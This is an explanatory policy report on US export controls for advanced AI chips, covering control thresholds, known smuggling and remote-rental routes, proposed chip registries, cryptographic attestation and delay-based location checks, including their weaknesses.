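# Registries and Active Searches for Export-Controlled AI Chips and Compute Clusters

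## What is controlled, and how chips are diverted

The United States requires a government license for exports of its most advanced AI chips to China and several dozen other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. Users in China have still obtained the restricted computing power, sometimes through smuggling and sometimes through arrangements the rules allowed. Two kinds of verification could show how well the controls work. A registry records where approved chips and clusters are located and checks that they are there. An active search looks for unrecorded chips, clusters and training runs.

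### Chips, servers and clusters

An AI chip, also called an accelerator, is a processor that performs very many simple calculations at once. Training an AI model and running the finished model, which engineers call inference, both consist mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers. The best-known AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs). CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, uses "AI chip" and "GPU" interchangeably and names Nvidia's A100, H100 and Blackwell as examples.

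Data centers usually buy the chips already installed in servers, along with ordinary processors, memory and cooling. According to GZERO Media, some servers are as big as a refrigerator and weigh thousands of pounds, even though they contain only a few chips. A cluster connects many servers through a fast network so that thousands of chips can exchange intermediate results and work on one training run. It may fill part of one data center or span several. These size differences matter for verification because a loose chip fits in a suitcase, while moving a server takes a forklift and housing a large cluster takes a building with a large supply of electricity.

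The reasons for the controls are military. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that AI models trained on the controlled chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems. In May 2025 guidance, it also mentioned electronic warfare, radar and hypersonic missiles. The same chips have many civilian uses, and *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, cites medical diagnosis alongside the modeling of nuclear explosions. Since nobody can tell a military chip from a civilian one by looking at it, the controls are based on the chip's speed and who will receive or use it.

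### How TPP decides what needs a license

The regulatory measure of speed is total processing performance, or TPP. For a single processing unit,

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length,

and the TPP of a chip is the sum over all its processing units. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate computations (multiply two numbers, add a third), in trillions per second. The factor of 2 follows the custom of chip makers, whose data sheets count each such computation as two operations. The bit length is that of the longest number going into the multiplication.

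A chip that performs 150 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800. A chip that performs 300 trillion per second on 8-bit numbers has the same TPP. If a chip supports several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest result among them.

A TPP of 4,800 is also the main threshold, and an H100 is far above it. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates 12 million TPP with about 750 H100 or H200 chips, or roughly 16,000 TPP each. Regulators can also add up TPP across a whole cluster, and in November 2026 BIS set 12 million TPP as the threshold for renting computing power to companies from restricted countries.

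A limit on TPP alone would leave buyers free to replace a few large chips with many small ones. A second measure, performance density, narrows that gap. It is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic circuits in square millimeters, leaving out those made with older, flat transistors. The rule of October 2023 combines the two measures under entry 3A090 of the US control list:

| Part of entry 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
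|---|---|---|
| a | 4,800 or more | any |
| a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

For instance, a 300-square-millimeter chip with a TPP of 1,800 has a density of 6, so it comes under part a even though its TPP is well below 4,800. The entry does not cover chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centers, such as gaming chips, unless their TPP is at least 4,800.

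The controls also cover servers and other equipment that contain a controlled chip. A foreign-made chip that is subject to the US rules remains subject to them inside a foreign-made board or server, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

### The rules from October 2022 to May 2026

BIS issued the first of these controls on October 7, 2022, for exports to China. They covered advanced chips, computers containing them, and supercomputers. Whether a chip was controlled depended at the time partly on its interconnect speed, the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips.

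In October 2023 BIS replaced that criterion with performance density and extended the license requirement to 43 countries, partly to stop shipments through third countries, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes. Officials would presume approval for many of the added countries, but would presume denial for Macau and for Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China.

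Starting November 17, 2023, the 2023 rule also required a license for exports to any destination if the exporter knew that the recipient or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to keep Chinese companies from setting up data centers abroad to train their models.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have gone much further by requiring licenses worldwide. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes the rule's three groups of countries. Eighteen allies could receive unlimited quantities, arms-embargoed countries faced a presumption of denial, and every other country had a default allocation of 790 million TPP, or roughly 49,000 H100s at 16,000 TPP each. BIS never enforced the rule and announced in May 2025 that it would not do so.

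A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security loosened its policy for some chips. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify. The exporter must show that the total TPP of the product sent to China and Macau is no more than half of what US customers have received. It must also name any intended remote users from China and seven other places, and have an independent US laboratory test a sample from every shipment. The tests confirm what the chips can do but don't help establish where they are later.

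This easing applies only to exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. A Chinese company that wants H200s for a subsidiary in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial, and so does a dealer who wants to re-export them to China from a third country.

By the spring of 2026, some exporters were unsure whether the requirement for such subsidiaries still existed. For the most powerful chips, the AI Diffusion Rule had moved it into a section of the regulations that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later said it would not enforce. On May 31, BIS said in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the requirement had applied continuously since November 2023. Bona fide data center operators could still use the chips they already had until further notice.

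### Four routes around the controls

Research institutes and universities in China bought restricted Nvidia chips through 2025 and 2026, and GZERO Media notes that the purchases are public record. Buyers have had four main ways to access the chips' computing power, and they often combine them.

In many of the known schemes, the exporter declares a customer in a country with looser rules, and an intermediary there sends the chips on to China. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* (2026), a law firm overview, summarizes a case in which US prosecutors alleged this of shipments supposedly bound for Malaysia and Thailand. A genuine sale to a Malaysian company generally needed no license before November 2026, but sending a controlled chip to China through Malaysia has needed one since October 2022, because the rules cover re-export from one foreign country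 to another as well as export from the United States. The rules also cover transfers within China, but US officials can't enforce them against a dealer in Shenzhen who resells a smuggled chip, and the resale breaks no Chinese law.

Shell companies hide the customer rather than the chips' location. In one US indictment, the alleged buyer was Janford Realtor, a Florida firm with no legitimate role in the chip industry. Using such a front doesn't make an unlicensed shipment to China legal. Hidden ownership is a harder case, because the chips may stay in Singapore as declared while the company that owns them has a parent in Beijing. Such a sale could be lawful until November 17, 2023, but after that date it required a license. As BIS first wrote it, the requirement depended on what the exporter knew, so buyers had a good reason to hide the parent behind layers of holding companies.

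Other schemes disguise the equipment itself. In a case the Justice Department calls Operation Gatekeeper, smugglers allegedly replaced the manufacturer's labels with an invented brand and declared the goods as "adapters"; one defendant has pleaded guilty. The disguise can also come after delivery. Employees of the server maker Super Micro are accused of a scheme that used dummy servers to deceive American inspectors and a hairdryer to remove labels and serial numbers. The false paperwork and the unlicensed shipment behind such relabeling were illegal throughout the period, although relabeling a server is not in itself an export.

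Remote rental differs from all of these because it doesn't require anyone to move chips or lie. A company in China pays a data center in another country, such as Malaysia, to use its chips over the network, and never takes possession of them. Much of this was legal. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its regulations because the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the customer. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 for a bill to bring remote access expressly under export control law, but the bill had not become law by November.

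Even so, supplying controlled chips to a Chinese company's own data center abroad required a license after November 2023. According to WilmerHale, BIS holds that the same requirement already applied where a restricted company remotely used more than half of a data center's computing power. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* reports that BIS warned in May 2025 that supplying chips to cloud providers could fall under its catch-all controls. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* describes the underlying concern as the training of AI models for military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction. An ordinary Chinese software firm was probably within the law if it rented a modest share of a foreign-owned cluster, but may not have been if it rented nearly all of one.

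### Correct declarations and complete declarations

An export-control registry records approved chips or clusters, their holders, and their locations. Holders update it when they move or scrap equipment. An inspector checks an entry by comparing it with the equipment at the listed location. For example, if a company has declared 1,000 H100s at a site in Malaysia, an inspector confirms the declaration by finding 1,000 genuine H100s there with the right serial numbers.

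The inspector has learned very little about another 500 chips that the same company bought through a front and installed in a different town. Those chips make the declaration incomplete, and checking the listed 1,000 will not reveal them, however carefully it is done. Finding them takes an active search, which looks for chips, clusters or training runs that are missing from the record or contradict it. The searcher has no list of serial numbers and must start from traces such as customs data, resale offers or a building's electricity use.

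The four routes pose different problems for the two methods. If a registered server has gone to China and a dummy stands in its rack, the registry entry is false, and a good enough check can expose it. Chips that left the United States as "adapters" may never have had an entry. With remote rental, every chip can be present and correctly listed, so a registry that records only hardware cannot reveal the diversion because it does not identify the customer.

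Both methods can miss a violation, and both can raise a false alarm over an innocent holder, for instance because a technician replaced a faulty board and forgot to report it. Detection probability is the chance that a check reveals a violation when there is one. A high detection probability is not enough to show how far an alarm can be trusted.

In a hypothetical registry of 10,000 servers, smugglers have diverted 100. A check with a detection probability of 90 percent finds 90 and misses 10. If the same check wrongly flags 5 percent of the 9,900 servers that are in order, it also produces 495 false alarms, so only about 15 percent of the alarms are real (90 out of 585). A stricter standard for raising an alarm would reduce the false alarms but would usually miss more diverted servers. Which error is worse depends on what officials do after an alarm, because they can tolerate many more mistaken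 phone calls than mistaken seizures.

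## Registering individual chips

As of early December 2026, no government publicly runs a full registry of AI chips. Chipmakers know which serial numbers they sold, exporters keep shipping papers, and data centers have their own inventories, but nobody combines these records so that officials can track a chip from manufacture to destruction. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, and Congress is close to passing a bill that would let the US Commerce Department keep such a record for exported chips.

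### From the factory to the scrapyard

A registry could first record a chip at the factory that makes it, as one of many identical pieces on a silicon wafer, or at the plant that cuts the wafer apart, tests the pieces and packages the good ones. Factories are easier to watch because there are so few of them. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) counted fewer than two dozen worldwide that could make chips at 14 nanometers or smaller, as efficient training chips require. But some of the pieces are always defective, so a count at the factory overstates the number of working chips. A count after packaging is more accurate but misses anything that disappears between the two plants. Shavit would therefore also secure the transport between them and make whoever last held any missing pieces responsible for them.

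Each chip receives an identity once it is packaged, and its registry entry lists the maker and model. A server builder then mounts the chip on a board and puts the board in a server. The board and server have their own serial numbers, so the registry also has to record which chip is in which machine. At each sale, the seller reports the transfer and the buyer confirms receipt. Until then, the chip counts as in transit and the seller is responsible for it. The data center adds its address when it installs the server.

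Keeping the entry correct after that takes more work. If a technician sends a failed board away for repair and installs a replacement, the entry is wrong until someone records the swap. If the data center sells its old servers, the new owner has to register them, which a buyer who wants to stay hidden won't do. Scrapping gives a dishonest holder the best opportunity to report chips as shredded and sell them instead, because nobody expects to see the chips again. The registry should therefore count a chip as destroyed only with proof, such as remains with a legible serial number or a report by an independent witness. Shavit suggests an investigation whenever one owner loses a large number of chips or destroys them beyond recognition.

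### Serial numbers and secret keys

All of this depends on telling one chip from another. The three common ways to do so differ greatly in how easy they are to fake.

| Identity | How to copy it | How to move it to another chip |
|---|---|---|
| Printed serial number | Print a second label | Peel off the label or swap the casing |
| Number readable by software | Make the host computer report a false number | Same method; the number inside the chip stays where it is |
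| Secret key | Extract the key from inside the chip | Extract the key and build something that answers with it |

A printed serial number costs almost nothing, and most makers already issue one, as *OHGOOD a coordination body for compute governance* notes in proposing a shared register. It is also the easiest identifier to fake. In the Super Micro case, a hairdryer was allegedly enough to remove the labels.

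Many chips also carry a software-readable number burned into the silicon. Changing that number is hard, but a smuggler may not need to. If an official requests it over the internet, the reply comes from a computer the holder controls, and a modified program on that computer can return any number. The number is much more useful to an inspector standing next to the machine with trusted equipment.

A secret key lets a registry identify a chip even if the computer containing it reports a false identity. The maker stores a private key inside each chip and enters the matching public key in the registry. To check the chip, the registry sends it a new random number. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns the signature, which the registry verifies with the public key. Replaying an old answer doesn't work because the number is different every time. This procedure, called attestation,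 can also prove which firmware (built-in control software) the chip is running.

A valid signature shows that the answer came from the registered chip or from someone who has extracted its key, but it doesn't show where the chip is. A request sent to an address in Kuala Lumpur can travel on to Shenzhen and back. Timing-based location checks rely on the extra delay, which may reveal the detour.

Extracting a chip's private key is the main way to defeat attestation. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call protecting this key the main security issue for chips that report their own location. Shavit assumes that an owner with unlimited physical access can eventually break a chip's protections. Tao Burga, in rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, replies that a smuggler may have to break thousands of chips separately,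 which perhaps only a state-backed group could manage. Most such attacks also damage the chip in ways a later inspection would reveal. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, therefore argues that the hardware should make tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors' seals and cameras do, but needn't make it impossible. This approach requires occasional inspections of the chips.

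Many recent chips already support attestation because cloud customers want it for their own security. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar (2026) considers it a relatively cheap basis for checking exports, but warns that it reveals little about chips that are being shipped or stored and have not yet been switched on. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are more cautious in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They expect severe security problems if the owner is a hostile state, and think that some insecure chips may need to be replaced.

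### Counting the missing chips

Once every chip has an identity, the registry's keeper can check whether the totals add up:

chips produced = confirmed in place + in transit + proven destroyed + unaccounted for.

The last number is whatever remains after subtracting the other three from production. Suppose that the registry covers one million chips and shows the following at the end of the year:

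| Status | Chips |
|---|---|
| Confirmed in place | 930,000 |
| In transit | 45,000 |
| Proven destroyed | 15,000 |
| Unaccounted for | 10,000 |
| Produced | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,000 chips unaccounted for, 5,500 are running where they should be, but their owners haven't sent in the paperwork. Another 3,500 broke or got lost, and nobody kept proof. Smugglers took the remaining 1,000. If the smuggled chips are H100s, they add up to about 16 million TPP, which is above the November 2026 threshold for remote rental. But they are only 0.1 percent of production, and the registry's keeper sees only the total of 10,000.

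The chance of detecting smuggling from the number of unaccounted-for chips depends on how much that number normally varies. Suppose that in years without smuggling it is normally distributed, with an average of 9,000 and a standard deviation of 1,000. If officials investigate whenever it exceeds 11,000, about 2 percent of years without smuggling will trigger a false alarm. If smugglers take 1,000 chips, the expected number rises to 10,000, and the chance of an investigation is only about 16 percent. If they take 4,000, the chance is about 98 percent. If better paperwork cut the standard deviation to 250, officials could lower the threshold to 9,500 and have about a 98 percent chance of detecting the loss of 1,000 chips, with the same rate of false alarms.

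Officials can do better by looking at individual chips. Chips can be counted exactly, unlike the powders and liquids that nuclear inspectors often have to weigh for their own accounting, and the registry lists the serial number and last holder of every missing chip. Late paperwork usually arrives eventually, but smuggled chips stay missing. If 5,000 of the 5,500 late reports arrive within 90 days, smuggled chips rise from 10 to 20 percent of those still missing. Officials can also compare holders. A typical distributor with 5,000 chips should have about 50 unaccounted for, so officials would know to contact one with 400 unaccounted for first.

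Smugglers can keep their chips out of the last row in two ways. They can leave the chips listed as in transit, which a deadline for confirming delivery would prevent, or the holder can falsely report that the chips are still in place. In the example, a false report about all 1,000 chips reduces the unaccounted-for total to 9,000, the average for a year without smuggling. The total alone can't reveal this, so someone has to check some of the chips reported as in place.

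### Who would keep the record

Shavit developed one of the first detailed designs for a chip registry in 2023, though its purpose was to let rival countries verify that nobody is breaking agreed rules on training large AI models. Chips would save occasional traces of their work, and inspectors would examine a random sample. This requires a complete list of who owns which chips, which Shavit calls a chip-owner directory, since a company could otherwise train a model on undeclared chips. The inspections would also test the directory, because an owner who has secretly resold a chip can't produce it when an inspector asks for it by serial number.

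Shavit estimates that if there were 10 million chips in the world, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 a year, or 2.3 percent, to have a 90 percent chance of catching a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic calculations of training) within 30 days of its end. That would take roughly 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. The estimate only holds for chips listed in the directory, because inspectors draw their sample from it.

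Later proposals keep the basic idea. Scher and Thiergart propose locating chips through declarations and inspections, or by monitoring factories, and then tracking the chips from there. They prefer this to searching for secret data centers because hidden sites are hard to find, several small ones can train a model together, and the supply chain for chips is narrow. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) discusses a registry whose users must report possessing, transferring and decommissioning chips. It adds that spreading a training run over many sites wastes computing power, so an evader needs more chips and has more to hide from the registry.

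The proposals disagree more about who should run the registry. A chip maker could start soonest, since it issues the serial numbers and knows its first buyers. However, it loses track of chips after a resale, knows nothing about its competitors' chips, and might be reluctant to look for smuggling by good customers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) favors a new international body modeled on the IAEA or the satellite organization Intelsat, with a central database of owners, transfers and declared uses. It notes that chips are harder to track than satellites, because companies make millions of them a year and they are easy to carry. Such a body is the most plausible operator for countries that distrust each other, but they would first have to agree to create it.

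For export controls, a national agency is the more obvious choice to run a registry because it can demand information and punish those who withhold it. *Report Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy* proposes that BIS run the registry and that the US extend its rules on foreign-made products so that the agency could follow ownership abroad. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist proposed a smaller step, in which BIS would collect much more detailed information on the location and ownership of controlled chips, partly through a new notification requirement (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say*, 2025).

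The Chip Security Act would allow, but not require, the US government to keep a registry of controlled chips. The original bill, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), would let the Commerce Department record each chip's location and current end user, and demand the necessary information from holders of export licenses. The U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated June 28, extends the duty to provide information to anyone who helps design, make, sell, guard or distribute chips for export. It requires Commerce to make exporters use some method of detecting illegal diversion within a year, but the record remains optional. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported in December that congressional leaders had cleared the act for inclusion in the annual defense bill with few changes. Congress still had to pass that bill.

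Governments currently collect much less complete information. BIS has its license files and, since November 2026, receives monthly reports on some exports. Malaysia's trade minister said the same month that data centers there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. These disclosures could become a partial register of chips in an important transit country, but an import declaration doesn't show whether a chip is still there a year later.

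### Chips that the registry misses

A registry that starts with new chips leaves out all those already sold. Shavit estimated in 2023 that there were hundreds of thousands of these, and warned that many lacked the necessary security features and that governments might not be able to find them. Older chips matter less as faster ones replace them, but they can still add to a registered cluster. If a company declared 8,000 new chips and secretly owned 4,000 older ones that were half as fast, it would have the equivalent of 10,000 new chips, 25 percent more than regulators knew about. Mixing old and new chips in one training run used to be inefficient, but *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* cites recent methods that make it practical.

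A government could order owners to declare their old chips, but a smuggler would ignore the order, and the maker's sales records trace chips only as far as the first dishonest buyer. *The Closing Window* (2026) urges governments to identify existing stockpiles now, because tracking chips becomes much more difficult once they are spread among many small owners. It suggests selling fewer chips directly to small buyers and offering them cloud access instead. That would make the chips easier to count, but it would also lead to more remote rental, which a chip registry can't monitor. The OHGOOD proposal would include doubtful types of chip from the start, since they are easier to remove later than to find again.

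A registry also misses chips from makers outside the system. A US registry, for example, wouldn't cover a processor that Huawei makes and sells in China. This hardly affects the detection of smuggled Nvidia chips, but it is a serious problem for estimating how much computing power China has. An international registry would need the cooperation of every country with an advanced chip factory, or at least a way to detect new factories. Shavit suggests detecting them by tracking sales of lithography machines, which print circuits onto wafers.

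The Chip Security Act also doesn't direct Commerce to apply its requirements to chips inside the United States. If a front company buys servers in Florida and ships them abroad labeled as something else, there may be no export entry to check. A registry that begins at the factory would at least show that the Florida company was the last known holder. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a nonprofit, asked BIS to register large collections of advanced chips in the United States, but that registry would miss a small front company that keeps its chips only briefly.

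False entries are harder to deal with because the chip looks properly registered. A holder can give the right serial number but the wrong owner, or confirm that a server is still in place months after it left. A secret key makes it difficult to register a chip that doesn't exist or substitute one chip for another, but it doesn't show whether the company named as the owner is a front.

### Cost and confidentiality

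The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Foster's account is therefore weak evidence, though Nvidia already offers customers an optional location service. The dispute is mostly about locating chips automatically, while a basic record of serial numbers and owners requires no new technology.

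Registering chips would cost money. Grunewald and Fist admit that stricter customer checks would be expensive for chip companies, but argue that companies with rapidly growing revenue can afford them. The burden would be heavier for a small data center that has to report every repair, and none of the main proposals includes a convincing estimate of that cost. Under the House text, Commerce would study the costs of the proposed security mechanisms before writing the rules.

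DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argues that Congress should give BIS more money and staff instead of making companies track chips, and that tracking would make foreign buyers doubt American products. BIS does need more money. Avellar writes that even the $450 million requested for 2027 wouldn't fully close the gap, and suggests that exporters or accredited private auditors do some of the checking, although no accreditation system exists yet. But even with more staff, BIS would still need a registry, because inspectors are far more effective if they know which chips should be at a site.

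The objections about confidentiality concern both the chips and the database. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that the same chips run in sensitive American government and military systems, so a hacker who found a flaw in the security mechanism could locate or even disable them. It points in particular to a passage in the 2025 bill that ordered a study of ways to modify how illicitly acquired chips function. The House text of June 2026 drops that passage and states that the act doesn't direct Commerce to require a kill switch or anything else that hinders the chip.

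Supporters also reply, for example in an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, that a chip can send a signed message without revealing anything about the customer's data. This addresses the fear that officials could read a company's models or files, but not the risk that someone steals the registry, which would show who owns the world's largest clusters and where they are. The registry's keeper could reduce that risk by storing only approximate locations and keeping them separate from owners' names, but inspectors would then have to recombine the two before each site visit.

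## Checking where registered chips are

When a chip signs a random number with its secret key, the signature identifies the chip but doesn't show where it is. Measuring the response time helps narrow down the location. A fast response means the chip must be near the server that sent the number, because no signal travels faster than light. This method, called delay-based location verification, lets officials check many registered chips without visiting them. GPS is a poor alternative because, as AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) explains, satellite signals often can't get through data center walls, and a cheater can fake them.

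### From delay to distance

The check needs a trusted server, called a landmark, at a known location. The landmark sends the chip a random number to sign and measures how long the signed answer takes to arrive.

Signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, or 200 kilometers per millisecond. Since the signal has to go out and come back, the chip can be no farther away than half the distance it covers in that time:

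maximum distance in km = ½ × 200 × round trip in ms = 100 × round trip in ms.

Suppose a chip registered in Singapore responds to a landmark there in 12 milliseconds. The chip must be within 1,200 kilometers of the landmark, which rules out mainland China, more than 2,000 kilometers away. The chip could still be outside Singapore, because Kuala Lumpur, Jakarta and Ho Chi Minh City are all within 1,200 kilometers. A second landmark can narrow the area. If the chip responds to one in Kuala Lumpur in 3.5 milliseconds, it is within 350 kilometers of that city, which rules out Jakarta and Ho Chi Minh City but not Singapore.

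In Taiwan, a 12-millisecond answer would not rule out that a chip is in mainland China, which is less than 200 kilometers away. The answer would have to arrive within about 2 milliseconds, or exactly 1.8 milliseconds for a landmark 180 kilometers from the mainland coast. A chip at the other end of the island, 300 kilometers from the landmark, would fail this check because its answer takes at least 3 milliseconds. Taiwan would therefore need landmarks close to its data centers.

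The measured time also includes the time the chip needs to compute its signature. If that took 3 milliseconds, it would hardly matter in Singapore, but every chip that really was in Taiwan would fail the check. The registry could subtract the 3 milliseconds only if its operators were sure that nobody could make the chip sign faster.

Real answers are slower than the formula's ideal because cables follow indirect routes and busy routers delay messages. Congestion only adds time, so the landmark can repeat the test many times and keep the fastest answer. A slow answer proves very little, since the chip may be far away or may be nearby on a bad connection.

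### How a holder could cheat

The holder of a smuggled chip can easily delay its answer but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a challenge sent from Singapore and the answer to it take at least 26 milliseconds in total by fiber. Putting a computer in Singapore to receive the challenge doesn't help, because it lacks the chip's key and must forward the challenge to Shenzhen. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) counts this limit as the method's main strength, because added delay only enlarges the area where the chip could be. AI Frontiers notes that the area could grow to cover the entire globe, which would itself be suspicious, though a smuggler would still prefer that to an area centered on Shenzhen.

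Avellar is less sure that cheats can only add delay, and warns that they could shorten it with unused private fiber or other fast links. Whether this works depends on how the registry converts time into distance. The formula assumes a perfectly straight fiber, so a private cable can't make a chip seem closer than it is. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes systems that instead use past measurements to find the most likely location for a given set of delays. These can be more precise than the formula, but a chip on an unusually fast link will seem closer than it is.

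A radio link could, however, because signals travel through air at almost the full speed of light, about 300 kilometers per millisecond. A cautious registry would therefore allow 150 kilometers per millisecond of round trip instead of 100. This makes no difference to the Singapore example but a large one in Taiwan:

| Landmark | Distance to mainland China | Fastest answer | Limit by fiber | Limit by any link | Is the mainland ruled out? |
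|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | over 2,000 km | 12 ms | 1,200 km | 1,800 km | Yes |
| Taiwan | 180 km | 12 ms | 1,200 km | 1,800 km | No |
| Taiwan | 180 km | 1.5 ms | 150 km | 225 km | Only if the link is fiber |
| Taiwan | 180 km | 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km | Yes |

The check works only if the key stays secret. Someone who extracted it could store it in a small computer next to the Singapore landmark and run the chip in Shenzhen. Every answer would still be fast and correctly signed, so measuring the delay would not reveal the chip's real location. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told AI Frontiers that, according to Nvidia's documents, the key is on the chip itself, and that extracting it would take highly specialized tools. Scher and Thiergart also worry about the firmware. The H100 appears to have some protection against reinstalling older firmware, which may contain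 known flaws, but they doubt this protection is secure enough and think new chips could be necessary.

An attacker could also target the landmarks. Avellar points out that someone who took control of one could report false times. Comparing times from several landmarks makes this deception harder, provided the same attacker doesn't control them all.

The easiest way for a holder to avoid the check is to keep the chip from responding, by switching it off or blocking the landmark's messages. But honest holders' chips also sometimes don't respond, because they have failed, are in storage or run in a data center with no outside connection. For chips in transit, officials need other tools, such as trackers hidden in shipments.

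The number of chips that stop responding at once can still help officials judge the cause. Avellar cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year because of hardware and memory failures. At that rate, a site with 2,000 chips would replace about nine a year. If 200 of them stopped responding in the same month, ordinary failures would be a very unlikely cause, but a power cut or a network fault might explain it. Losing contact with nine chips over a year would look normal, so a patient smuggler could avoid suspicion by diverting a few at a time. A registry would therefore need a deadline for restoring contact, after which someone visits the site or the holder has to produce the chip. The same deadline should apply to newly sold chips that never come online.

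### What the tests have measured

Researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the landmarks in the demonstration ran on Google Cloud Run, an ordinary commercial service, which suggests that a registry could rent its landmarks instead of building them. Avellar calls the prototype rudimentary, and neither source gives a figure for how accurately it located the chips. The demonstration is good evidence that an H100 can take part in such an exchange, but it doesn't show whether the method could distinguish a chip in Taiwan from one in Fujian.

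Alpay and Alpay (2026) report measurements for other Nvidia chips in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*. They rented machines from cloud providers and used public measurement servers to try to confirm the machines' advertised locations. They also checked each machine against 11 false locations around the world.

Their first test, of a machine in Sofia, went badly. They obtained delays from 30 reference points, but the tightest limit on its location was a circle with a radius of 3,168 kilometers. This ruled out nine of the false locations, including New York and Singapore. It couldn't rule out Reykjavik, so the researchers had to use other evidence, such as the network operator's name.

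They then used many more measurement points, with much better results:

| Chip | Measurement points used | Radius around the nearest point | Estimated position relative to the declared site | False locations ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 168 | 79 km | within 44 km | 11 of 11 |
| V100 | 167 | 298 km | within 270 km | 11 of 11 |

The B200's reply reached a nearby measurement point in 0.79 milliseconds, which gives the 79-kilometer radius. No measurement point was that close to the V100. Both tests used about the same number of points, so the difference came from the distance to the nearest one. The researchers also discarded one point in the B200 test because its measured delay was physically impossible, probably because its operator had registered the wrong location. A registry that relies on public measurement servers would have the same problem.

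These results show how well delay can locate a machine whose operator isn't trying to cheat. The answers came from the computer's network connection and carried no signature from the chip, so a relay could have sent them. Alpay and Alpay propose to solve this by fingerprinting the chip, using the pattern of tiny differences in how fast its parts reach its memory. Their software told two chips apart without error, but they were different models. A registry would have to distinguish thousands of chips of the same model, and for that Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research by others.

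Supporters' claims about the method's accuracy are consistent with these numbers. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* gives a figure of about 50 miles (80 kilometers), almost the same as the radius for the B200. Dorsey claims only that the method can identify the country, and Scher and Thiergart call its precision relatively low. An accuracy of 80 kilometers could distinguish Taiwan from the mainland, but the V100's 298 kilometers could not. Neither would reveal that a holder had moved a chip across town to an undeclared building, which only a visit could show.

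Good coverage can be cheap. Avellar puts the firmware at less than $1 million and a network of landmarks at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The network figure matches an estimate in Transformer of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each. By comparison, one server with eight H100s costs several hundred thousand dollars. A network limited to the countries with the most smuggling would cost less, but it would miss chips that passed through other countries.

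### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, TRT World reported that Nvidia had privately demonstrated optional software that estimates a chip's location from communication delays to Nvidia's servers. Nvidia made its monitoring service, now called Fleet Intelligence, generally available in May 2026.

TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes how Fleet Intelligence works. The customer installs an open-source program on each server, which reads data about the chips and sends it to an Nvidia cloud service. The program supports Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but it offers cryptographic attestation only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, have hardware that can sign challenges, as the H100 demonstration showed. But without attestation, Fleet Intelligence has to rely on what the holder's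 computer reports, which a dishonest holder could change.

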